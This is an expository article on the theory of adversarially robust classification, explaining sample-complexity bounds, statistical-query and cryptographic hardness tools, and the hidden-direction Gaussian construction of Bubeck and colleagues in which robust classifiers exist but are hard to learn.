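# Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently: statistical-query and cryptographic separations

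## What it means for a robust classifier to exist but be hard to learn

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or cat or dog for a photograph. Neural networks do this with high accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they often change their answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, people cannot tell the altered photograph from the original. A classifier is robust if small, deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer.

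Years of effort to make classifiers robust have had limited success. One possible explanation, explored in theoretical work since 2018, is that a good robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but no learning algorithm can find it in a reasonable amount of time. The evidence consists of artificial tasks built so that all of this can be proved, either for a restricted kind of learner or under a cryptographic assumption. How much such a result matters depends on what "exist" and "hard to learn" mean.

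### Tasks, errors and the robustness radius

Most of this literature uses the set-up from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018). A classification task is a family of pairs (D0, D1) of probability distributions over points with d coordinates, with one distribution per class. The learner knows the family but not which pair is the true one. It receives n independent samples from D0 and n from D1, and outputs a classifier f that maps every point to 0 or 1.

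Learning is a problem only because the family contains many possible pairs. If it contained only one, a programmer could write a good classifier for that pair into the algorithm in advance, and the algorithm would not need any data.

The ordinary error of f on class i is the probability that f gives the wrong answer on a fresh sample from D_i. For robustness, fix a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a number ε, the robustness radius. The ε-robust loss of f at a sample x of class i is

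ℓ_ε(f, x, i) = 1 if some z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + z) ≠ i, and 0 otherwise.

The classifier therefore fails at x if it misclassifies even one point in the ball of radius ε around x. It is (ε, δ)-robust for the pair if its average robust loss is at most δ on each class. When ε = 0, this average is the ordinary error. The task is robustly feasible if every pair in the family has an (ε, δ)-robust classifier. It is robustly learnable with n samples if a single algorithm, given n samples from any pair in the family, outputs such a classifier for that pair with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because a learner can raise its success probability to 1 − η by increasing the sample by a factor of order log(1/η).

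A toy example shows how much the two kinds of error can differ. Let points of class 0 sit at (0, −5) and points of class 1 at (0.1, 5). The rule "answer 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 0.05" makes no ordinary errors, but adding 0.06 to the first coordinate of a class 0 point makes the rule misclassify it. The rule "answer 1 if the second coordinate is positive" withstands any change smaller than 5. Both rules are easy to find here. In the hard tasks, a fragile signal like the first coordinate is still easy to find, but the robust signal is hidden.

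How large a radius is depends on the scale of the data. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, call a classifier maximally robust when its radius is within a constant factor of the diameter of the data, so that it withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves. For real-valued inputs, the radius is usually measured by Euclidean length or the largest change in any one coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), and for strings of bits it is measured by Hamming distance, the number of bits flipped.

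### Which label counts after the change

The robust loss above compares f(x + z) with i, the class of the original sample (the fixed label). Another definition compares it with the true class of x + z (the true label). Both are in use, sometimes within one paper. Bubeck and colleagues use the true label in their introduction and the fixed label in their formal definitions. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019), the main follow-up on the cryptographic side, does the same. The theorems in both papers concern the fixed label. More recent theory also follows this convention. For example, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses the fixed label to define adversarial risk for a pair of class distributions.

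Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, grouped existing definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the new prediction with. Some use the original label, some use the true label at the new point, and others use the classifier's own earlier prediction. Under the last of these, any change in the prediction counts as a successful attack, even if the new prediction is correct. The fixed-label and true-label definitions coincide if the true class never changes within the ball, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. This condition is plausible for imperceptible changes to photographs but fails for points near the border between two classes.

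Suppose the true rule on the number line is "class 1 if x ≥ 0", the sample is x = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. An adversary can move the sample to −0.05, where the true class is 0. A classifier that implements the true rule exactly outputs 0 there, so it has no true-label error, but it has a fixed-label error because the original sample's label is 1.

Under the true-label definition, a robust classifier always exists, because the true rule is itself robust at every radius. But a classifier with low error may still be far from robust. For inputs uniform over strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that an adversary can raise the error of any classifier from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits out of 10,000. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also uses true labels, and reports that the distribution-free guarantees of ordinary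 learning theory have no robust counterpart under this definition.

Under the fixed-label definition, whether a robust classifier exists depends on the geometry of the two class distributions, D0 and D1. If a classifier is robust at a sample x of class 0 and at a sample y of class 1, the balls of radius ε around x and y cannot share a point, so in Euclidean space x and y lie more than 2ε apart. Conversely, if nearly all of D0 lies in one set and nearly all of D1 lies in another set more than 2ε away, then the rule "answer 0 within ε of the first set, and 1 elsewhere" is robust. This argument does not bound the time needed to evaluate the rule or to find it.

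Fixed labels also have a practical advantage. As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, one usually cannot measure true-label error, because nobody has labels for the altered points. The classes in the constructed tasks are well separated, so the choice between the two definitions matters little. From here on, "robust" has the fixed-label sense.

### Existence, computability and learnability

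Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the two distributions, not on how long any such classifier takes to run. In complexity theory, an algorithm is usually called efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the dimension or input length. A rule that needs 2^d steps per input is useless at d = 1,000, however well it classifies.

Learnability demands more, because the learner has to find a good classifier from samples, using only polynomially many samples and polynomial running time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), a survey of the standard theory of efficient learning, adds that it would be unreasonable to let an efficient learner output a classifier that takes a great deal of computation to evaluate. An efficiently learnable task therefore always has an efficiently computable classifier, but the converse fails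 in the constructions.

Having enough examples to identify a good classifier does not guarantee that a learner can find one in a reasonable time. Suppose a secret string of 200 bits determines the right classifier, which leaves 2^200 candidates. By the standard bound in Servedio's survey, about 1,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any candidate consistent with all of them has ordinary error of at most 10%. Finding a consistent candidate by trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. A similar bound holds for robust classifiers, so when a robust classifier exists, a lack of data cannot explain much of the difficulty of learning one.

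Here, a separation is a task that is easy to learn without robustness but hard to learn robustly, even though a robust classifier exists. The definition requires ordinary learning to be easy because tasks that are hard to learn in every sense have been known since the 1980s and have no particular connection to adversarial examples.

"Hard" has a weaker and a stronger sense here. In the weaker sense, no efficient learner outputs a classifier that meets the robustness condition. Adversarial examples might then exist but be impossible to find in reasonable time, in which case they would do little harm. Degwekar and colleagues therefore use the stronger sense, which requires a single efficient procedure for altering samples that works against every efficient learner. Any classifier such a learner outputs must label the altered samples correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.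 For existence, they require a classifier that, on at least 99% of samples, is correct at every point of the ball around the sample.

### Five explanations of adversarial vulnerability

Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; there is enough data, but the computation is intractable; or the right algorithm exists, but nobody has found it yet. The follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues added a fifth case, in which a robust classifier exists, and might even be easy to specify, but no efficient program can evaluate it. Degwekar and colleagues later presented the five cases as possible "worlds".

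| Explanation | A robust classifier exists | An efficiently computable one exists | Few examples suffice | An efficient learner exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None exists | no | no | – | no |
| None is efficiently computable | yes | no | – | no |
| Too many samples needed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Learning is intractable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Right algorithm not yet found | yes | yes | yes | yes |

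The view that no robust classifier exists has theoretical support only for particular models of data. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a result by Fawzi and colleagues, who suppose that a smooth function generates each image from a list of Gaussian random numbers. Treated as a vector, the list has length about √d, and changes of constant length are enough to defeat any classifier. The size of the resulting change in the image depends on how steeply the function can vary. But people recognise pictures, and tiny changes rarely fool them. Bubeck and colleagues infer that the model may fit real images only with a function so steep that the bound is weak. Degwekar and colleagues also take human vision as a sign that efficient robust classifiers exist for natural tasks. This evidence is informal, because human vision makes errors, some altered images do fool people, and nobody has written down the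 function that a human observer computes.

Schmidt and colleagues gave the standard example for the view that robustness takes too much data. Their example uses two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions whose centres are a distance of order √d apart. One sample is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that tolerates a constant-sized change in every coordinate at once takes a number of samples that grows at least like √d. This gap is only polynomial and does not make learning infeasible.

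In practice, it is hard to rule out that the right algorithm has yet to be found. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote in May 2018, the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was less than 50% accurate under very small changes to the images, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95% on unaltered images. These results are equally consistent with an intractable problem and an unsolved one. The right algorithm was clearly what was missing when Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. State-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples for most points, even though measuring a point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

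Before 2018, there was no worked example for the explanation that robust classifiers exist but are intractable to learn. An example shows that this is possible, but not that it is true of photographs or speech. Degwekar and colleagues also warn that the five worlds are coarse, since polynomial time stands in for efficiency and a large constant accuracy stands in for success.

### The tools for proving hardness

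It is hard to prove that no efficient learner exists, because nobody has ruled out that P equals NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, Servedio explains, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a rule consistent with the data for any reasonable class of rules, and hardness results of this kind would fail. Theorists therefore either restrict what the learner may do and prove hardness without unproven assumptions, or assume that some well-studied problem is hard and show that an efficient learner would solve it.

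This literature restricts learners to the statistical-query (SQ) model of Michael Kearns. An SQ learner chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over D0 and over D1, each with an error of at most τ. It never sees individual examples. For example, the learner might ask what fraction of class-1 points have a positive third coordinate. If the truth is 0.61 and τ = 0.01, any answer from 0.60 to 0.62 is allowed. With real data, answering T such queries requires roughly T/τ² samples, so a thousand queries at this precision require about ten million. Many standard methods fit the model, including logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, but nearest-neighbour classification does not because it depends on particular examples.

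SQ hardness is evidence that a problem is hard to learn, but it isn't proof, because some problems that are hard for SQ learners are easy for learners that see individual examples. Suppose the inputs are random bit strings, and the label says whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd or even. A learner that sees examples can treat them as linear equations modulo 2 and solve for the secret set quickly. An SQ learner can test a candidate set by asking how often it predicts the label, but the answer is half the time for every wrong candidate, even one that differs from the secret set in a single position. Kearns proved that no efficient SQ learner exists for this problem.

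The cryptographic results start from computational indistinguishability. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm, given a sample, can tell which of them it came from noticeably better than by guessing. This can hold even when the distributions never overlap. In a secure public-key system, for example, the recipient can always tell encryptions of "yes" from encryptions of "no", but the two are computationally indistinguishable to anyone without the private key.

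A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. A computer can find the product quickly, but no one knows an efficient way to recover the primes from it on an ordinary computer. Degwekar and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions a minimal assumption in cryptography, since very little cryptography is possible without them.

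Cryptographers use one-way functions to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. A generator that turns 100 bits into 200 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, a tiny fraction. With unlimited time, one could list all its outputs and tell them apart from random strings almost without error.

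A pseudorandom function is a function selected by a secret key, and anyone with the key can evaluate it quickly. Someone without the key can request its value at a million inputs of their choice and still be unable to predict the next value noticeably better than by flipping a coin. Servedio recounts that Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of efficient learning in 1984, immediately saw that no efficient algorithm can learn such a function, even though polynomially many examples determine it.

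Some of these problems come with a trapdoor, a piece of side information that makes the hard direction easy. Servedio illustrates this with a version of the RSA cryptosystem. The person setting up the system picks two primes p and q that each leave remainder 2 on division by 3, and publishes N = pq. Anyone can then encrypt a number x as x³ modulo N. With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55, and x = 7 becomes 343 modulo 55, which is 13. Someone who knows p and q can compute the exponent d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3 = 27 and recover x, because 13 to the 27th power modulo 55 is 7. Anyone can factor an N this small, but with primes of many hundreds of digits, the standard assumption is that nobody can decrypt efficiently without the factors. In a learning task, the robust classifier uses the trapdoor to classify quickly, but the samples do not reveal the trapdoor in any form that an efficient learner can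 use.

Error-correcting codes require no unproven assumptions. A code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some of the bits have changed. A simple code repeats each bit five times and corrects up to two errors per block by majority vote. An adversary who chooses which bits to flip can corrupt a message bit with only three flips, so repetition protects long messages poorly. Better codes spread the information over the whole encoded string. Degwekar and colleagues use codes that can be decoded quickly and that correct any pattern of errors in a constant fraction of the bits, up to just under a quarter.

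## Why few examples suffice when a robust classifier exists

Bubeck and colleagues prove that polynomially many examples are usually enough to learn a robust classifier when one exists and computing time is unlimited. Their short proof treats learning as choosing from a list of candidates.

### Choosing from a finite list

Suppose every pair (D0, D1) in the family has an (ε, δ)-robust classifier, and let F contain one such classifier for each pair. The learner draws n examples from each class. For every f in F, it computes the fraction of examples in each class for which f makes an error somewhere in the ball of radius ε around the example. It scores f by the larger fraction and outputs the classifier with the lowest score. This procedure is robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM). Ordinary ERM counts only errors on the unaltered examples, so a fragile classifier and a robust one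 get the same score if both fit the sample.

Robust loss looks harder to estimate than ordinary error because it involves infinitely many altered points. For a fixed classifier, though, it is still a single 0 or 1 per example, so its sample average approaches the true value as quickly as the average of a series of coin flips does. Let p be a candidate's true robust loss on its worse class. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how far such averages stray, every candidate's score is within a constant times √(p log|F| / n) of its p, with probability at least 2/3. The factor log|F| is the price of making this hold for the whole list at once. Now let n exceed a suitable constant times

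((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log|F|.

A candidate with p ≤ δ then scores at most δ + δ′/2, while any candidate with p > δ + δ′ scores more than that and so cannot have the lowest score. The output therefore has robust loss at most δ + δ′. The dimension, the radius and the norm matter only because they affect the length of the list.

With δ = 0, δ′ = 0.01 and 2^1000 candidates, the first factor is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 and the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is about 693, so the formula gives about 69,000 examples before constants. A direct count shows that the constant is close to 1 when δ = 0. If a candidate has robust loss above 1% on some class, the probability that it has no failures on n examples of that class is below 0.99^n. At n = 69,100, the expected number of bad candidates that pass this test is below 1/3. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. If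 the best classifiers have a robust loss of 5% instead of 0, the formula gives about 416,000 examples.

As with the 200-bit secret, the computing time is exponential, because robust ERM, as described, scores the candidates one by one. Scoring even one candidate can be slow, because the learner must decide whether any point in a ball changes the answer. The theorem does not rule out a faster way to search the list, so hardness needs a separate proof.

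If every robust classifier on the list can be written as a program of s bits, the list has at most 2^s members, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to s. Learning a robust classifier of polynomial size therefore never takes exponentially many examples. The bound is useless when the classifiers have no short description. For example, suppose the data consist of 2^k widely separated points with arbitrary labels. A robust classifier exists for every labelling, but the label of one point gives no information about the others, so the learner has to see a large share of all 2^k points. Ordinary learning needs just as many examples here.

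### Families with infinitely many members

If the family has a continuous parameter, such as the unknown centre of a cloud of points, the list may be infinite. The learner then usually uses a net, a finite set of pairs such that every pair in the family is close to one of them. It runs robust ERM over only the classifiers for the pairs in the net, and the logarithm of the net's size replaces log|F|. The size of the smallest net is called the covering number.

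This works only if a classifier that is robust for one pair remains nearly robust for its neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues allow two kinds of difference between neighbours:

- A small fraction δ′ of the probability may move any distance. Even if the classifier fails at every point that moved, its robust loss rises by at most δ′. The size of this fraction is the total variation distance.
- All of the probability may move a distance of at most ε′. The ball of radius ε − ε′ around a point's new position lies inside the ball of radius ε around its old one, so a classifier that was correct throughout the old ball is correct throughout the new one. The cost is a reduction of ε′ in the radius.

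If both are allowed, a net of size N makes the family (ε − ε′, δ + 2δ′)-robustly learnable from about ((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log N examples.

With only one of the two allowances, the net can be far too large. Suppose all of a class's samples lie at one unknown point between 0 and 1. Distributions at 0.500 and 0.501 do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and no finite net exists under that distance alone. If points may also move by up to 0.01, 50 positions cover the whole interval. Small movements alone cannot match two distributions that each place one sample in a million at a different remote spot, even though ignoring those samples would barely change either distribution.

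Bubeck and colleagues use both allowances for data that resemble the output of a neural generative model, a network that turns random Gaussian numbers into, say, images. Let the network have ℓ layers, at most d units per layer and m weights between −B and B. The learner does not know the weights. Rounding them to a fine grid changes the output for a random input x by at most the total change in the weights times ‖x‖(dB)^ℓ. A sufficiently fine grid keeps this below δ′ except for rare, very large inputs, and the total-variation allowance absorbs those. Counting the grid points gives

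log N = O(mℓ log(dB/δ′)).

The number of examples is therefore polynomial, but not necessarily small. With a million weights, ten layers, d = 1,000, B = 1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.01, the formula gives about ten billion examples, ignoring constant factors, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. This is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be much lower. The result also assumes that the model matches the data to within a distance smaller than the robustness radius, which is hard to check for photographs.

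### The sample gap for two Gaussian clouds

The example of the two Gaussian clouds comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at yθ. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

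A natural learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results into a vector w, and classifies a new x by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. A single example reduces the ordinary error to 1%. But an adversary who can change every coordinate by ε can shift ⟨w, x⟩ by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. In a rough calculation, if w were exactly θ, the inner product would be about d and the shift at most about εd, which is too small to flip the sign at ε = 1/4. With one example, the inner product is still about d, but noise increases the size of w's coordinates to about d^(1/4), so the shift is about εd^(5/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and the shift becomes harmless once n is of order ε²√d.

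Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for values of ε up to 1/4. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learner's expected robust error is almost 1/2, about the same as that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the adversary does not have to tailor the attack to the classifier.

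The √d gap is compatible with the finite-list theorem because the gap compares robust learning with ordinary learning, whereas Bubeck and colleagues bound the total number of examples needed for robust learning. They observe that the hard Gaussian case amounts to about 2^d possible distributions, so their theorem gives a bound of O(d) examples. That is more than averaging needs but still polynomial. Averaging is also fast, so the Gaussian task has no computational barrier to robustness.

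The gap also depends on which classifiers the learner may use. In a second model from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class's secret pattern slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, but learners restricted to linear classifiers need √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand changes of order d^(−1/4). Rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 before applying the linear rule erases any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too.

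Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist small changes to images. It reached 47% accuracy on altered test images, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on altered training images. On MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, the same approach reached about 90%, with only a small gap between training and test accuracy. The method overfitted on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with a shortage of data but does not show what a better algorithm could learn from the same images.

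Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust loss into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. The second part does not involve labels, so unlabelled data can reduce it. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for the Gaussian and binary models that additional examples can at first widen the gap between robustly and ordinarily trained classifiers in error on unaltered inputs.

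### When the learner must look outside the class

Learning theory more often fixes a class of classifiers and allows any distribution of data. It usually measures the class by its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary learning, the learner needs only a number of examples roughly proportional to v, and it can output any member of the class that fits them. A learner that always outputs a member of the class is called proper.

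In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any finite number of examples, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for the data.

The construction starts with 3m points whose balls do not overlap. Each classifier answers +1 everywhere except at a few isolated points inside some of the balls, and no two classifiers share an exceptional point, so the VC dimension is 1. But a classifier is not robust on any ball that contains one of its exceptional points, and different classifiers fail on different combinations of balls. The data come only from balls on which one particular classifier is robust. After m examples, a proper learner can choose a classifier that is robust on the balls in the sample, but the sample does not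 reveal which other balls the data come from. With probability at least 1/7, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8. Combining the constructions for every m gives a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size. The rule "always answer +1" is perfectly robust on all these data, but it is not in the class.

This does not contradict the finite-list theorem. For a fixed m there are at most 2^(3m) classifiers, so the theorem gives a number of examples proportional to m, which grows without limit as m does. The failure also depends on the adversary having unlimited options. Montasser and colleagues show that when each input has only k possible alterations, proper learners sometimes need at least log k times as many examples. Relaxing the goal can remove the need for extra examples of this kind. For another constructed class, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*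 (2025) reports that estimating the best achievable loss takes log(1/ρ) times more examples when classifiers must withstand every perturbation than when they may fail on a small fraction ρ of them.

An improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class, can always succeed if v is finite. The 2019 method took a majority vote of classifiers in the class, but its guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in v. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a number proportional to v. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently gave the same bound when a perfectly robust classifier exists. In that case, a constant times (v + log(1/η))/α examples suffice for robust error at most α with probability 1 − η. When no member of the class is perfectly robust,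 a constant times (v + log(1/η))/α² examples suffice for robust error within α of the best member's. Both bounds match those for ordinary learning up to constants.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method runs robust ERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the n training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. When a perfectly robust classifier exists, the proof bounds the method's error by leaving out each example in turn, training on the others, and testing whether the vote is correct on every allowed alteration of the example left out. If q of these tests fail, each failure gives an altered point that the vote misclassifies.

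1. For each failure, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at the noted point. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the q points.
2. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q points, for q ≥ v. One pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
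3. A classifier is correct throughout the ball around every example it trained on. All the subsets behind that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.

These two counts are incompatible if q exceeds 60v, so at most 60v of the n tests fail, however large n is. A further averaging step turns this into the bound for new data.

This equality holds when robust and ordinary learning are each measured on their worst-case distribution. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so both kinds of learning take about d examples in the worst case. The Gaussian clouds are an easier case, where ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes about √d.

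A learner that needs few examples may still need a lot of computation. It can take the vote over a random selection of subsets instead of all of them, but Montasser proves that a learner relying on robust ERM sometimes has to run it a number of times exponential in v, however many examples it has. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, a number polynomial in v is enough, so an efficient algorithm for robust ERM gives an efficient robust learner. For a finite list of classifiers, one run is enough. In the task that Bubeck and colleagues prove hard for SQ learners, which hides the robust signal in a secret subspace, log|F| is O(d), so O(d) examples are enough and the remaining obstacle is searching the list.

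## Hidden-direction tasks: how the data are built

In the task that Bubeck and colleagues prove hard for SQ learners, the data look like Gaussian noise in almost every direction, but the two classes take well-separated values along a few secret directions. Anyone who knows these directions can classify the data robustly.

The idea comes from Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, who hid a single direction. They start with a distribution A on the number line and a secret unit vector v in d dimensions. To draw a sample, take a number from A as the coordinate along v, and add independent standard Gaussian noise in every perpendicular direction. The density is

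P_v(x) = A(⟨v, x⟩) · exp(−‖x − ⟨v, x⟩v‖²/2) / (2π)^((d−1)/2).

If A is concentrated near a few points, the samples form a stack of thin slabs perpendicular to v, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call "parallel pancakes". They used these to show that SQ algorithms are slow at learning mixtures of Gaussians. The word "robust" in their title refers to corrupted training data, not to altered test inputs. For a classification task, Bubeck and colleagues needed two stacks, one for each class, with interleaved slabs. They also needed more than one hidden direction.

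### Two sets of points with Gaussian moments

The j-th moment of a distribution is the average of x^j. If the mean of A were not 0, the average of the data would point along v. If its variance were not 1, the covariances between coordinates would reveal v. More generally, Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that if A differs substantially from a standard Gaussian in one of its first j moments, roughly d^j queries are enough to tell the data from pure noise. A therefore has to match many Gaussian moments while leaving gaps on the line for the other class.

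Gaussian quadrature, a classical method for replacing an integral by a weighted sum over a few points, meets both needs. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which start with He₀ = 1 and He₁ = x and continue by the rule He_(m+1) = x·He_m − m·He_(m−1). The next two are x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For a standard Gaussian variable g, the average of He_m(g)·q(g) is 0 for every polynomial q of degree less than m. He_m has m distinct real zeros, and quadrature gives the zero x_i the probability

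w_i = m! / (m² · He_(m−1)(x_i)²).

This distribution on m points matches the first 2m − 1 moments of the standard Gaussian. Its m weights solve m linear equations, which ensure that every polynomial of degree less than m has the same average under both distributions. Dividing any polynomial p of degree at most 2m − 1 by He_m gives p = q·He_m + r, with q and r of degree less than m. The term q·He_m has a Gaussian average of 0 and vanishes at all m points, so p has the same average as r under each distribution. The two averages of r are equal because r has degree less than m.

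The smallest useful pair comes from He₂(x) = x² − 1 and He₃(x) = x³ − 3x. The zeros of He₂ are ±1, and the formula gives each a weight of 1/2. The zeros of He₃ are 0, with weight 2/3, and ±√3, with weight 1/6 each.

| Moment | Standard Gaussian | ±1 | 0 and ±√3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6th | 15 | 1 | 9 |

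Both distributions match the first three moments of a Gaussian, but their fourth moments are 1 and 3. Yet they share no points, and their closest points, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart.

In general, one class uses the zeros of He_m and the other uses those of He_(m+1). Both match at least 2m − 1 moments, although Bubeck and colleagues need only the first m. The m zeros of He_m spread over an interval of length about 4√m, so neighbouring zeros are typically a few multiples of 1/√m apart. The zeros of He_(m+1) fall between them, so matching more moments brings the two classes closer together. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the zeros of one polynomial are at least a constant times 1/√m from those of the other. He_m is proportional to the derivative of He_(m+1), so He_(m+1) has a peak or trough at each zero of He_m. They bound the distance from these points to the zeros of He_(m+1) by comparing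 its differential equation with simpler ones.

### Blurring the points

The next step replaces each point by a narrow Gaussian bump. If x comes from one of the two discrete distributions and g is an independent standard Gaussian, the blurred value is

√(1 − δ)·x + √δ·g, with δ = 1/m².

Shrinking x slightly before adding the noise keeps the variance at 1. It also preserves the other matched moments, because the same formula applied to a Gaussian x would give exactly a standard Gaussian. From here on, A is the blurred distribution built from He_m, and B is the one built from He_(m+1).

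Each bump has a standard deviation of 1/m, much less than the gap of about 1/√m when m is large. At m = 100, the bumps have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the narrowest gap is about 0.1. A value would have to stray five standard deviations to reach the midpoint, which happens less than once in a million draws. Bubeck and colleagues define a set S_A around the points of A and a set S_B around those of B, still a constant times 1/√m apart, such that a value from A falls outside S_A with probability at most e^(−Ω(m)), and likewise for B. (Ω(m) stands for something at least proportional to m.)

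The blur gives both distributions smooth densities, which the original proof of hardness needs. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) later showed that matching moments is enough for SQ hardness without the blur, even for a distribution on isolated points. But the same paper notes that for one hidden direction and isolated points, algorithms outside the SQ model solve the problem in polynomial time from O(d) samples, however many moments match. These algorithms exploit the exact discreteness of the values through lattice reduction, which finds short integer combinations of vectors. Without the blur, the task would therefore be hard only for SQ learners.

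### Planting the values in k secret directions

If there were only one secret direction, an adversary could move a sample from a slab of one class to a slab of the other with a change of about 1/√m, so the robustness radius would shrink as m grew. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by repeating the signal in k perpendicular directions.

Let u₁, …, u_d be perpendicular unit vectors, of which the first k are secret. A sample of class 0 has k independent values from A as its coordinates along u₁, …, u_k, and standard Gaussian values along the rest. A sample of class 1 has values from B in the same k directions. With G for the standard Gaussian density, the two densities are

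D0: A(⟨x, u₁⟩) ⋯ A(⟨x, u_k⟩) · G(⟨x, u_(k+1)⟩) ⋯ G(⟨x, u_d⟩)

D1: B(⟨x, u₁⟩) ⋯ B(⟨x, u_k⟩) · G(⟨x, u_(k+1)⟩) ⋯ G(⟨x, u_d⟩).

Both classes have mean 0 and the same covariance matrix as pure noise, so no method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish them. Nearly all samples have length of order √d.

The family contains one such pair for each of 2^(d^c) subspaces, for some constant c > 0, and each subspace has its own fixed set of k directions. Any two of these subspaces are almost perpendicular. A unit vector in one has a projection of length at most d^(−0.49) onto the other, which is about 0.001 at d = 1,000,000. A family this large exists because random low-dimensional subspaces are usually almost perpendicular when d is large. The data therefore look almost exactly Gaussian to a learner that guesses the wrong subspace from the family, and the proof of hardness starts from this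 fact.

### Classifying by a vote

Someone who knows u₁, …, u_k can compute the k readings ⟨x, u_i⟩ for any input x. For a sample of class 0, nearly all of them fall in S_A. Bubeck and colleagues consider the region where at least 90% of the readings lie in S_A, and the corresponding region for S_B. A sample falls outside its class's region with probability at most e^(−Ω(km)). For any two points, one from each region, at least 80% of the directions give a reading in S_A for the first point and in S_B for the second, so these readings differ by at least the gap s between the sets. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squares of these differences add up, and the points are at least s·√(0.8k) apart. Since s is of order 1/√m, a classifier that picks the nearer region has a robustness radius of order √(k/m).

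A simple majority vote achieves robustness of the same order. Each reading votes according to whether it is closer to S_A or to S_B. An adversary who starts from a point in the class 0 region must change the votes of at least 40% of the directions, and each change requires moving a reading by at least s/2, so the total perturbation has length at least (s/2)·√(0.4k). Computing the vote takes k inner products and, for each reading, a search through a short list of points, so the task has an efficiently computable robust classifier.

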